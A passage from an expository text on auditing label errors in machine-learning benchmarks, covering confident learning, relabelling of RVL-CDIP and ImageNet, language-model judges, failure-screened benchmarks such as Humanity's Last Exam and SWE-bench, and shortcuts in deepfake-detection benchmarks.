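Suppose that pictures labelled "fox" have an average fox probability of 0.6, and pictures labelled "dog" an average dog probability of 0.8. These averages are the thresholds. A picture labelled "fox" that gets 0.15 for fox and 0.85 for dog reaches only the dog threshold, so it counts as a mislabelled dog. Another "fox" gets 0.45 for fox and 0.55 for dog. This picture reaches neither threshold and is left out of the table, although a simpler method that always accepts the classifier's first choice would count it as an error too. The thresholds therefore protect against a classifier that is habitually overconfident about some class.

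Step 4 estimates the error rate by scaling the counts. If 1,000 pictures carry the label "fox", and 600 of them count as foxes, 150 as dogs and 250 as neither, the method multiplies the fox and dog counts by 1,000/750. This gives an estimated 800 foxes and 200 dogs, for an error rate of 20%.

Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method finds the errors exactly under certain conditions, even when the probabilities are somewhat off. Their most important assumption is that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the item's true class. A leopard picture may be more likely to be labeled "jaguar" than "bathtub", but those chances must be the same for every leopard picture. The researchers used the method to estimate that 645 ImageNet pictures of missiles carried the broader label "projectile", and to find errors in MNIST, which people had assumed was error-free.

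Labelling mistakes often depend on the item as well as its class. Pet ferrets look like black-footed ferrets, so they are much more likely to get that label than other animals of the same true class are to get a random wrong one. A classifier trained on those pictures learns to label a ferret on a sofa as a black-footed ferret. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports a similar problem in CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, where the errors that confident learning found did not closely match those that people recognised.

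### Reading all 400,000 pages

RVL-CDIP, the standard benchmark for sorting scanned documents, provides the clearest test of such methods. It has 25,000 pages in each of 16 categories, such as letter, memo and invoice, all from the archives that American tobacco companies had to release after lawsuits. Its makers never published definitions of the categories, so Larson and Leach (2026) wrote some in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*. Seven student volunteers spent about two years checking every page against these definitions, and the project lead reviewed each page the students marked as wrong or doubtful.

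Faulty labels turned up on 10.5% of the pages, or 11.5% if doubtful cases count. The rate was 1.5% for résumés and 31.3% for letters. Of the 3,878 pages labeled as letters that received a new label, 84% were memos. About half of the mislabeled pages fitted none of the 16 categories.

According to Larson and Leach, confident learning does badly here because the classifier learns the mistakes. If the archive's staff habitually filed a certain kind of memo under "letter", a classifier trained on three quarters of the data will learn to label such memos as letters, and will confidently predict the same wrong label for those in the remaining quarter. Splitting the data protects against the classifier memorizing individual pages, but not against this error, because it occurs in every part.

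Pages that belong to no category cause a different problem, since the method flags a label only when another category looks more likely. The benchmark contains several hundred placeholder pages with the words "image not available", most of them labelled as advertisements. The test set has 54 of these pages. All 45 classifiers that Larson and Leach trained on the original labels classified all 54 as advertisements, including the 11 labelled as something else. A method that relies on those classifiers would leave 43 wrong labels unchanged and change the other 11 to advertisement, which is also wrong.

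The published scores show how thoroughly models can learn these habits. The best reported accuracy on RVL-CDIP is 98.8%. If 10.5% of the test labels are faulty, then even a model that was right on every sound page must have matched about 89% of the faulty labels, because

0.988 = 0.895 × 1 + 0.105 × m, so m ≈ 0.89

In virology, Llama matched only about 30%. Document classifiers match more because they train on labels with the same mistakes as the test set, and about 35% of the test pages have a duplicate or near-duplicate among the training pages. Some of their matches are also harmless, because 1.5% of the pages fit two categories and the recorded label is one of them.

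The human review has weaknesses too. Because the dataset's makers left no definitions, an "error" is a disagreement with rules that the auditors wrote later. For example, the auditors found cheques under both "budget" and "invoice" and assigned them to "budget" because they were more common there. That decision made every cheque labelled "invoice" an error, and 87% of the relabelled invoices moved to "budget". In a sample of 1,500 pages from five categories, agreement between reviewers was 0.74 on Fleiss's kappa, a version of the kappa statistic for more than two people. That is good, but different reviewers could still reach a somewhat different total.

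Reading every training page gave an error rate within a point of the estimate from a 5% sample. Three years before the full review, Larson and others had checked 1,000 training pages per category and estimated that 8.1% had wrong labels and another 1.7% had several valid ones. The full review found wrong labels on 9.0% of the training pages. The gap is larger than the random error of about 0.4 points either way, and it had more to do with how people judged the pages than with how many they read. Larson and Leach think that people who go through a whole category see more of its borderline cases and notice patterns that a sample hides.

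### Language models as judges of labels

A newer option is to ask a language model whether the recorded answer to a question is right. Unlike the classifier in confident learning, the model doesn't learn to judge answers from the benchmark's own labels, although it may have seen the benchmark during training. Gema and colleagues tried this on MMLU-Redux with 2024 models. Claude 3 Opus found the most faults, catching 84% of them when given text retrieved from the web. But it did so by flagging far too many questions, most of which had no fault.

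Newer models do better, though the results depend on what counts as a fault. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a test in which OpenAI's o1 reviewed the first 100 problems of GSM8K and identified invalid ones with 98% precision. Human reviewers had found about 30 invalid problems. In 28 of them, the automatic grader rejected correct responses, while one was ambiguous and only one had a wrong recorded answer. The test is therefore good evidence that a language model can detect faulty grading, but almost no evidence that it can detect wrong recorded answers.

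Language-model judges also need to be compared with a trivial rule. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) checked such judges against 8,042 human judgements, most of them about writing flaws in multiple-choice questions. On questions written for students, GPT-5 agreed with the human verdict 87% of the time, but a rule of always answering "no flaw" would have agreed 93% of the time. GPT-5's kappa was 0.30, against zero for the rule. On benchmark questions, GPT-5 beat the rule, with 81% agreement against 74% and a kappa of 0.50. Most of these flaws concern clarity and format, so a judge that is mediocre at spotting them could still be good at checking facts.

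Auditors have tried to make model judges more reliable by running them several times. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) used five runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search to examine each of the 1,047 test labels in MedCalc-Bench, a benchmark of medical calculations, and counted a label as suspect if a large majority of the runs flagged it. Repeated runs reduce the effect of random errors, but not of errors the model makes every time. Every run also saw the existing label and how it had been derived, which could have misled all five in the same way. The physicians who oversaw the work are the safeguard against these shared errors.

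Another approach is to look for labels that many models disagree with. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), a study of cybersecurity benchmarks, flagged a question when at least half the models chose the same answer and it differed from the recorded one. This produced 1,140 flags. GPT-5.4, restricted to searching authoritative security sources, checked 998 of them and found a wrong label in 23.8%, and people then validated its findings. The rest were mostly questions that many models got wrong in the same way or that the checker could not settle, so a majority vote among models would have been a poor substitute for evidence. The 23.8% covers only flagged questions and is not an error rate for the benchmarks. The filter also misses wrong labels that most models have learned to repeat.

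*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes a statistical filter based on the answers of 114 models to seven benchmarks. Item response theory, which is also used to design school exams, estimates each test-taker's ability together with the properties of each question. A question that strong test-takers miss more often than weak ones may be mislabeled. Of the items the filter flagged, 81% had wrong or subjective labels, compared with 3% of the others. One reward model, a model that scores answers to train other models, agreed with 78% of the detected wrong labels, while its peers agreed with 38%. This gap suggests that the model was trained on the benchmark or tuned too closely to it. The gap is also a direct measurement of m, which auditors usually have to infer.

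Even a filter that works this well doesn't give an error rate by itself. Suppose it flags 5% of a benchmark's items, and 81% of the flagged items and 3% of the rest are faulty. The overall error rate is then 0.05 × 81% + 0.95 × 3%, or about 6.9%, and the filter misses about two fifths of the faulty items. An auditor who checks only the flagged items would report about 4%. Auditors can correct this by treating flagged and unflagged items as separate strata within each subject and sampling from both.

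### Stopping when the estimate is precise enough

The designs so far fix the number of checks in advance. An auditor who instead recalculates the usual 95% interval after every item, and stops once it is narrow enough, will be wrong more than 5% of the time, because there are many chances to stop when the estimate happens to be off. A confidence sequence avoids this problem by using slightly wider intervals. With the stated probability, all of them contain the true value, so the auditor can stop at any point.

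*Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) combines such a sequence with a rule for choosing which records to check next. The method divides records into strata by label and another property, such as the camera that took the picture. After each check, it predicts the error rate in every stratum, then is more likely to draw from strata that have many unchecked records and an uncertain outcome. To avoid bias, it gives more weight to results from records that were less likely to be drawn. Poor predictions slow the audit but don't make the interval wrong.

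In a test on 33,403 expert-verified wildlife records from Kenya, the method needed a median of 603 checks to estimate the share of wrong labels to within 2 percentage points. An earlier method with the same kind of guarantee needed 4,021. A standard interval for a fixed sample would need 1,481 checks, but that calculation uses the true variance, which a real auditor doesn't know.

The same study shows that an error rate may be the wrong thing to estimate. Payments to Kenyan landowners can depend on a score for species diversity, and the wrong labels inflated that score by 65%, from 4.94 to 8.16. Mistaking a cow for a lion adds a rare species, while confusing two common antelopes barely changes the score. Benchmarks are often used to decide which of two models is better. If both models give the same answer to an item, correcting its label changes their scores by the same amount, so an auditor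 who only needs the gap between the scores can check just the items where the answers differ.

The savings apply only to a single overall estimate. If an auditor spread 603 checks over MMLU's 57 subjects, most subjects would get about ten, and ten sound items are still compatible with a fault rate of 26%. Judging each subject takes closer to 100 checks per subject.

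## Checking benchmarks that kept only what models got wrong

Builders of newer benchmarks often choose items based on how models answer them, which the builders of MMLU and ImageNet did not do. Once the leading language models answered more than 90% of MMLU correctly, the test no longer separated them well. This is the reason that the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and their contributors (2026) give in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* for building Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions written by experts.

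The easiest way to get a harder test is a failure screen. The builder runs a few models, the filters, on a large pool of candidate items and keeps only those the filters get wrong. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) presents ImageNet-A, a set of photographs from sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist. The set excludes every photograph that ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, recognised or for which it gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. *ImageNet-Hard* (2023) presents a set of images that CLIP failed to classify correctly in any of 324 attempts, each with a different zoom or position.

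When an image's recorded label is wrong, a model that identifies the object correctly is marked wrong every time. Builders take repeated failure as a sign that an image is hard, perhaps because the object is half hidden or seen from an odd angle, so they can mistake mislabeled images for hard ones.

### How a screen concentrates wrong labels

Suppose a pool of 1,000 items contains 50 with wrong labels, and a benchmark keeps only the items where a model's answer doesn't match the label. If the model is right on 90% of the 950 correctly labelled items and matches a fifth of the wrong labels by accident, the benchmark keeps 95 correctly labelled items and 40 mislabelled ones. The share of wrong labels rises from 5% to 30%. With a more accurate model, the share is even higher. If the model is right on 98% of the correctly labelled items and still matches a fifth of the wrong labels, the benchmark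 keeps 19 correctly labelled items and 40 mislabelled ones, so 68% of it is mislabelled.

In general, let e be the share of the pool with wrong labels, c the share of those mislabelled items that survive the screen, and f the share of all items that survive. A pool of N items then yields N × e × c mislabelled survivors out of N × f survivors, so the share of wrong labels among the survivors is

q = e × c / f

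The screen raises the error rate whenever c is larger than f, meaning that mislabelled items survive more often than the average item. With a single filter, c is 1 − m, where m is the rate at which the model matches faulty labels. A builder usually knows f from counting, but not e or c, because measuring those requires someone to have already checked every label in the pool.

### Screening ImageNet with 103 classifiers

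Two groups have relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) describes the newer relabelling, ReImageNet. Seven trained annotators, none of them an expert in wildlife, worked through related classes together. They studied each class's pictures and wrote a working definition before labelling anything, then drew a box around every object that stood out at first sight.

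They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, that 33.3% of the images showed objects from several classes, and that 3.8% showed nothing from any ImageNet class. One photograph labelled "Saharan horned viper" showed a sidewinder, a similar-looking American snake, which the annotators confirmed by tracing the picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, used these labels to check the images that failure screens keep. The study ran 103 public classifiers: 67 trained on ImageNet's own labels, 22 image-text models such as CLIP, and 14 models pretrained on much larger collections. A model failed an image when its first choice differed from the original label. Guo made the screens stricter by requiring more models to fail or by showing each model more random crops of each image. The baseline error rate was 11.1%, slightly below Volkov and colleagues'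 figure, because Guo set aside the 2% of images with an unsure annotation and accepted duplicate classes as correct.

The table gives four of the screens. The last two columns follow from the formula.

| Screen | Images that survive (f) | Wrong labels among survivors (q) | Mislabelled images that survive (c) | Correctly labelled images that survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 fails | 23.5% | 27.6% | 58% | 19% |
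| Four models fail (rule of ImageNet-D) | 10.8% | 41.4% | 40% | 7% |
| CLIP fails 324 crops (rule of ImageNet-Hard) | 3.3% | 53.6% | 16% | 1.7% |
| All 66 classifiers fail | 3.8% | 61% | 21% | 1.7% |

For the strictest screen, c = 0.61 × 0.038 / 0.111, so about 21% of the mislabelled images got through, compared with about 1.7% of the correctly labelled ones. Mislabelled images were therefore about twelve times as likely to survive. At least one of the 66 classifiers still matched the wrong label on about four out of five mislabelled images, probably because, as in the tobacco archive, the classifiers had trained on data with the same kinds of mistake.

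Another 26% of the images the screen kept had a correct label but showed several labelled objects, so a model could name an object in the image and still be marked wrong. Only 11% showed what the screen was supposed to find, a single, correctly labelled object that none of the models could name.

A strict screen therefore works much like the methods for detecting label errors described in the last section, except that the builder keeps the flagged items. Guo tested this comparison by selecting the images with the lowest average classifier confidence in the recorded label, taking as many images as the screen had kept. Of these images, 58% had wrong labels and 77% were also in the screened set.

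These figures are only as reliable as the relabelling. ReaL, the older of the two relabellings, gives an error rate of 15.7% overall and 69% among images that pass the strictest screen. The two relabellings agree on whether a label is right for 86% of the images, but Cohen's kappa is only about 0.39. Annotators also struggle with hard images, so a screen may well select their mistakes along with the original ones.

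Models were also used in both relabellings. ReImageNet's annotators saw CLIP's top 20 guesses for each picture, and Volkov and colleagues admit that such suggestions may have influenced them. If so, some labels count as wrong partly because models disagreed with them, which would inflate q. The best answer to this worry comes from CIFAR-10, where the reference is about 50 human votes per image. Only 0.8% of CIFAR-10's test labels differ from the most common vote, yet the strictest screens each kept between 13 and 36 images, about half of them mislabelled (7 of 13 in one case). These samples are tiny, but the effect is at least as strong when the reference labels are made without models.

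### Predicting the damage, and where the prediction fails

Across the ImageNet screens, the error rate among survivors depended mainly on how many images survived. Guo's fitted curve is approximately

q ≈ 1.30 × e / f^0.47

so each halving of the survivors multiplies the error rate by about 1.4. A builder who keeps a tenth of a pool with 5% wrong labels should expect about 19% wrong labels in the result.

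Guo fitted the curve on the classifiers trained with ImageNet labels, then tested it on screens made from the other two families. For each family, it missed the measured error rate by 2.4 percentage points on average. This good result shows that the curve carries over to new screens, but the test used the same images, so it didn't check whether the curve carries over to new ones. For replays of two published screens on the same images, a slightly more detailed version of the curve missed by 0.1 points for ImageNet-D and 6.3 points for ImageNet-Hard.

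The curve was less accurate on new pools. On CIFAR-10 its predictions were off by 10.1 points on average, because the best filters there rarely fail on a correctly labelled image. On ImageNetV2, the remake of ImageNet's test set, 67% of the images that all 66 classifiers got wrong had wrong labels, while the curve had predicted 46%. In both cases the curve underestimated the share of wrong labels among the images kept by the strictest filters.

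ImageNet-A's rule errs in the opposite direction. Its builders used 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and had the filter choose among those 200 only. Guo replayed the rule on the 10,000 validation images of those classes and found that 24.1% of the images it kept had wrong labels, while the curve predicted 60.4%. The restriction explains the gap, because it cuts the share of images kept from 6.9% to 2.3% without making the filter any better at picking out wrong labels. By the formula, mislabelled and correctly labelled images drop out at about the same rate, with survival falling from 30% to about 9% for the former and from 5.3% to 1.9% for the latter.

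The same arithmetic seems to work for questions with no single true answer. VQA v2 is a benchmark of questions about pictures, each answered by ten people, and Guo called an official answer disputed if fewer than half of the ten had given it. The official answer was disputed for 19% of all questions, and for 66% of those that six vision-language models all failed. The curve from ImageNet predicted the disputed shares to within 1.6 points on average. When Guo instead accepted any answer that at least three people had given, which is closer to how VQA is normally scored, the error grew to 7.9 points.

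A benchmark builder can use a curve like this to see that a problem is likely, but someone still has to check a random sample of the surviving items to measure its size in a new pool.

### What checking the survivors by hand can do

The replays cover only the automatic step. Builders usually clean up afterwards, and ImageNet-A is the best evidence that this can work. Its builders had people select clear pictures of a single object. For Guo, one volunteer who saw no model outputs labelled 200 images from the finished benchmark and could decide on 140. Of those, 10% had wrong labels (95% interval 5% to 16%). This error rate is no higher than the 11.1% for ImageNet as a whole, and the interval also contains the 6.5% for the 200 classes that ImageNet-A covers.

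The finished ImageNet-A shows no measurable enrichment in wrong labels. The evidence is thin because the volunteer marked 60 images as unclear, and the share of wrong labels could be anywhere from 7% to 37% depending on how many of those are mislabeled. Nobody measured the label error rate of the original web photographs either, so the screen may have concentrated wrong labels that people then removed. AdVQA, a set of picture questions that people wrote to fool models, gives a similar result. Only 10.5% of its answers are disputed, against 19.2% for VQA v2, but its builders had also discarded questions that annotators judged invalid.

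The check of ImageNet-A also showed the limits of automatic judges. Guo had two language models that can read images, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, look for wrong labels, and counted an image only if both models flagged it. They found 68% of the wrong labels in pictures selected by ImageNet screens, but only one of the 14 that the volunteer found in ImageNet-A. An auditor who tested the judges on the first set and then relied on them for ImageNet-A would have reported an error rate well below half the volunteer's figure.

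Manual cleaning did much less for ImageNet-Hard. Its builders removed 2,280 images with debatable labels and estimated that 14.7% of the remaining labels were wrong. About half of the 10,980 images come from ImageNet, so Guo could match 5,646 of them to ReImageNet's annotations. Of the matched images with a settled annotation, 32% had no correct label among the benchmark's accepted answers. In a sample from the other sources, which are mostly sketches and ObjectNet (photographs of household objects in unusual positions), the same volunteer judged 41% of the labels wrong. For ObjectNet alone the figure was 66%, but its labels record what the photographer placed in front of the camera, so some labels judged wrong may correctly name objects that nobody could recognise from the picture.

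A third of the labels are wrong, so many answers were marked incorrectly, but these errors largely cancel in the best model's score. On the ImageNet images that contain at least one ImageNet object, the model scored 64.3% with the original labels and 65.3% when Guo accepted only the classes that annotators had found in the picture. The interval for this 1.0-point change is −0.2 to 2.2, so there may be no real change. Under Guo's marking, 26% of the model's former errors counted as correct, which added about 9 points. Another 13% of its former successes counted as wrong because it had named objects that were not in the picture, which removed about 8 points.

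The same model also matched the recorded label on 50.8% of the images that contained no ImageNet object. It had evidently learned in training the habits of the people who labelled ImageNet, and those habits offset most of the points it lost to wrong labels. A small correction to this model's score therefore doesn't show that the labels are good. The ranking changed little, with top-ten models moving by at most two places. More generous scoring, which accepts the annotators' classes but still credits the old labels, raises the best model's score by 8.0 points, so a "corrected" score is ambiguous unless the scoring method is given with it.

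CLIP's ViT-L/14 model was the filter for ImageNet-Hard, and the builders kept exactly the images it got wrong. Its score therefore cannot be compared with other models' scores. It ranks last of 103 models on the benchmark's ImageNet half, and 101st under the more lenient scoring.

A builder can still get a hard test from a screen by verifying the items that survive it. Guo took the 5,735 validation images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers got wrong and kept those that both relabellings confirmed as showing only the labelled object. Models not used in the screen scored 22% on the 5,735 images and 44% on the verified ones, far below their 79% on all validation images. But only 444 images passed, which makes the standard error much larger, and the checking used up the saving that made the screen attractive.

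### Humanity's Last Exam

Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics and researchers, wrote questions for this benchmark and submitted them with answers and worked solutions. Before any human reviewed a question, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 tried it, as did o1-mini and o1-preview if it had no images. A question with a short exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could pass if one model got it right, to allow for a lucky guess. Of more than 70,000 submission attempts, about 13,000 passed. Reviewers cut these to about 6,000 candidates, and the 2,500 public questions and a private set came from those.

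The formula shows how easily wrong answers could pass this screen. If 5% of the 70,000 attempts came with a wrong answer and no model matched any of them, all 3,500 would have passed, and 27% of the 13,000 survivors would have been wrong. The 5% is invented, and many attempts were probably reworded versions of earlier ones. But contributors were competing for prizes of $5,000 for the 50 best questions and $500 for the next 500, and one who was honestly mistaken about the answer was more likely to get a question through the screen than one who was right.

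Expert review was the safeguard, and it was weaker than it sounds. The organisers did not expect reviewers to verify each solution in full, only to judge whether the question met the guidelines. After release they offered rewards for reports of errors, and they ran audits of their own. Three groups have since put numbers on the faults:

| Who checked | What they checked | How | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
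| The organisers | 200 questions from all subjects, in the second of two rounds | Students from leading US universities solved them, then discussed disputes with the organisers and the question's author | Experts disagreed with 15.4% |
| The organisers | A set of biology, chemistry and health questions | Several reviewers per question, with a reply from the author | About 18%, or 25% if one dissenting reviewer is enough |
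| FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI tools for science | 321 chemistry and biology questions without images | An AI agent that searches the literature, then human experts | About 29% wrong or misleading |
| Alibaba researchers | All 2,500 questions | Outside experts, repeated attempts by models, then in-house experts | 668 sound, 1,143 revised, 689 undecided |

FutureHouse published its audit of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam in July 2025. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that it also released a smaller set of vetted questions. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. Since FutureHouse looked at all the questions of this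 kind, its figure for wrong answers has no sampling error, and any dispute must be about how it judged the answers.

The organisers dispute it on two grounds. The first is the number of reviewers. In some cases one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that settled the question and that the others had missed, so a single dissent is a poor reason to call an answer wrong. This has force, and the fall from 25% to 18% shows how much it matters. (It also gives the question's author, who may have won a prize for it, a say in the verdict.)

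Their second reason is harder to accept. They say that some questions rest on a contributor's own laboratory experience, which outsiders can't easily check in the literature, and that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option. Yet *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* describes its answers as "unambiguous and easily verifiable". An answer that only its author can confirm may be true, but its authenticity is unknown, and a model that follows the published evidence to a different answer will lose a point.

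The Alibaba audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), is the most thorough. Outside specialists judged each question, answer and worked solution, and strong models attempted each question eight times. In-house experts then passed 668 questions unchanged. For those that looked repairable, two expert teams independently proposed corrections, and in-house experts chose or combined them to produce the 1,143 revised questions. One medical question described a complete palsy of the nerve that controls most eye movements, but the original answer placed the damage in the wrong part of the brainstem. The corrected answer is the midbrain, where that nerve begins.

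The other 73% of the exam isn't necessarily faulty, because Zhai and colleagues passed a question only when they had positive evidence that it was sound. Many of the revisions changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect a score. The results allow a rough estimate of how many questions had faults that could affect a score. GPT-5.2 gained 38.0 points on the text questions whose wording or answer had changed, and 9.95 points on the full set of text questions. If its scores on the unchanged questions stayed the same, the changed ones make up 9.95/38.0, or 26%, of the set. The results for most of the other models give almost the same figure. So about a quarter of the questions had such faults, which is nearer to FutureHouse's 29% than to the organisers' 15.4%, although FutureHouse looked at only two subjects.

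Zhai and colleagues report an average gain of 7 to 10 points on the full set. The seven models in their results table gained between 7.8 and 11.5 points, and their order stayed the same, except that the revision broke one tie. Part of the gain could be an artefact. The people repairing the questions could consult earlier answers by models, and if this pulled the repaired answers towards the models' answers, every score would rise. Alibaba also makes the Qwen models, but the one in the table gained 8.2 points, which is on the low side, so there is no sign that the revision favoured it.

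The kind of fault depends on the subject. Among the questions that did not pass the first stage, the recorded answer was wrong for 36.8% in mathematics and 38.2% in biology and medicine, though over 92% of these questions were well posed. In computer science, nearly all the faults in the questions were notation or formatting errors. In physics, engineering and the humanities, fewer than 30% of the answers passed, and the experts could not decide about most of the rest.

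Part of that last result comes from the method, because the repair stage did not cover engineering or the humanities. The percentages also overstate the error rates for whole subjects because they leave out the 668 sound questions. The size of the overstatement depends on how many of those questions each subject supplied.

### Audits that look only at failures

An auditor can also look for faults in a finished benchmark by checking the items that models got wrong. This is efficient because models are more likely to be marked wrong on faulty items. For the same reason, the fault rate among the checked items tends to overstate the error rate of the whole benchmark.

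OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. OpenAI had run its o3 model 64 times on each task and picked the ones o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each of these, and another team checked every problem they flagged. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

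In 49 of them, the tests were too narrow and accepted only solutions written in a particular way. One task is to add support for Python's type hints to a program that draws diagrams of code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the task, so a working solution that gives its function another name fails. In another 26, the tests were too wide and checked for things that the task didn't request. A task from SymPy, a mathematics library, describes one bug in a function, but its tests come from a change that fixed three. Models often fixed the described bug and failed the tests for the others. The remaining seven had other kinds of faults.

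These 82 tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark. If the engineers judged correctly, that is a floor for the share of faulty tasks, since nobody reviewed the other 362. Turning the survivor formula around shows how much is missing. The error rate of the whole set is

e = q × f / c

Here q is 59.4%, f is 138/500, or 27.6%, and c is the unknown share of all faulty tasks that are among the 138. Then e is 16.4% if c is 1, 20.5% if o3 reliably solved a fifth of the faulty tasks, and 33% if it reliably solved half.

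In an earlier audit, Brand and Denain guessed at c. They checked 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the five best systems on the leaderboard could solve and judged 14 invalid. At that 35% rate, invalid tasks among the 85 would make up about 6% of the benchmark. Assuming the same rate for tasks that only one or two systems had solved raised the figure to 10%, so they put the overall rate between 5% and 10%. OpenAI's engineers found 82 faulty tasks, more than the 50 at the top of this range. Different standards may explain some of the gap, although Brand and Denain say that theirs was deliberately strict. They also counted no faults among the tasks that most systems solved.

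Auditing only the tasks a model failed is risky, because a model can pass a faulty task for the wrong reason. OpenAI identified 31 tasks that it considered nearly impossible but that its GPT-5.2 model had solved. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task does not clearly specify. The model's written reasoning mentioned that Django had introduced the parameter around version 4.1, which it had evidently learned in training. As models are trained on more of a benchmark's source material, they will pass more of its faulty tasks, and an audit of failures will miss those tasks.

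A stratified audit avoids this by checking the tasks models failed and the tasks they solved as separate groups. If engineers checked a random 100 of the 362 remaining tasks and found five faulty, they would estimate about 18 faulty tasks among the 362 and about 100 in the whole benchmark, or 20%. The 100 extra checks would take less work than the 138 OpenAI has already done.

OpenAI's next audit, in July 2026, partly addressed this. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* covers all 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark OpenAI had recommended as a replacement. An automatic filter checked each task, its tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the 731), while a panel of five engineers per task judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench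 Pro.

Because the filter did not depend on whether models failed a task, this audit could find tests weak enough to let an incomplete fix pass. The engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%. No human reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter passed, so the engineers' 34.1% is again a minimum if their judgements are right.

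## Checking benchmarks of real and fake media

A deepfake is an image, video or sound recording that AI software has generated or altered to pass for a genuine one. Benchmarks for deepfake detection software mix real and fake items and label each one according to how it was made. A virologist can check the answer to an exam question by working it out, but nobody can identify a good fake just by looking or listening, so the evidence for the label has to come from the item's history.

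That history also lets detectors score well for the wrong reason. Benchmark builders seldom get real and fake items from the same source. They might take the photographs from a 2009 research collection and generate the fakes themselves, so that the two classes also differ in file format, size, age and subject. A detector that learns one of these differences, known as a shortcut, can score close to 100% on the benchmark and then fail when real and fake pictures reach it through the same channel.

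An auditor can look for shortcuts with five checks:

1. List where the items of each class came from, and the evidence for their labels.
2. Compare the classes by file format, pixel size, compression, age and topic.
3. Train a simple classifier on those features alone, without the picture or the sound. If it beats guessing, the benchmark contains a shortcut.
4. Replace the source of the real items and test the detectors again.
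5. Test the detectors on material that has circulated online.

### Two ways to score a detector

Balanced accuracy, which Huang and Yang used for websites, averages the accuracy on each class. With two classes it is

balanced accuracy = (recall + 100% − false-positive rate) / 2

Recall is the share of fakes that a detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of real items that it flags by mistake. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and one minus the false-positive rate. A detector that gives the same answer every time has a balanced accuracy of 50% on any mix of real and fake items, but its plain accuracy depends on the mix. *Fair Talking-Bench* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark with eight fake videos of a talking person for every real one, so a program that always answered "fake" would be right 88.9% of the time. TALL, one of the existing detectors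 tested on it, scored 88.5%.

Most detectors give each item a score and flag those above a threshold. The AUC (area under the curve) does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real item. Guessing gives 50%, and a lower value, such as TALL's 35.8%, means that the detector tends to score real items higher than fakes.

A detector can have a respectable AUC and still perform poorly in use. Miyachi and Uys (2026) report in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* that their own company's detector had an AUC of 82.2% on the videos of Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of deepfakes that circulated that year. At a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of real videos, it caught only 24% of the fakes.

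### Where each class comes from

The papers that introduce benchmarks usually name the sources of both classes, though seldom side by side.

| Benchmark | Source of the fakes | Source of the real items |
|---|---|---|
| GenImage | Eight image generators | ImageNet |
| Chameleon | Online communities that share AI art | Unsplash, a site for photographers |
| ITW-SM | Accounts that openly post AI images | Verified accounts on the same social networks |
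| FairTalking-Bench | Flickr portraits, which eight programs animated to speech from TED talks | Three older video collections |

Only ITW-SM takes its real and AI-generated images from the same websites. Konstantinidou, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Challenges of AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild*, collected 5,000 of each from Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X, so the same platforms had processed both. The real images come from trusted pages, though, and the generated ones from artists and fans of AI tools, who choose different subjects. The labels also depend heavily on the account. The researchers looked through every image by hand, which should catch an ordinary photograph on an AI artist's page but probably not a convincing fake that a trusted account posted in good faith.

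Many benchmarks take their real examples from the same few collections. Keuper and Keuper (2025), in *Deepfakes*, traced the sources of 15 datasets for detecting generated images. Eight take photographs from ImageNet, which dates from 2009, and seven from LSUN, a 2015 collection of scenes and objects. Most of the pictures are small. If a benchmark adds fakes from new generators every year but keeps these photographs, its false-positive rate will still be measured on images from the cameras of fifteen years ago.

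Newer collections help less than their dates suggest because the photos in them can be years old. Keuper and Keuper read the camera data of the iPhone pictures in LAION-5B, a web collection from 2022, and found that the pictures were seven to eight years old on average and that few were taken after 2020.

A detector can also use a picture's topic or type as a shortcut. *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector built from a model that links images with text. It measures whether a picture lies closer to "an AI-generated image" or to "a real image". Genuine paintings, illustrations, screenshots and similar images scored 0.8 to 3.6 standard deviations closer to the AI side than photographs did. That bias could raise a detector's score on a benchmark that takes its fakes from art communities and its real pictures from photographers.

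### Format and file size

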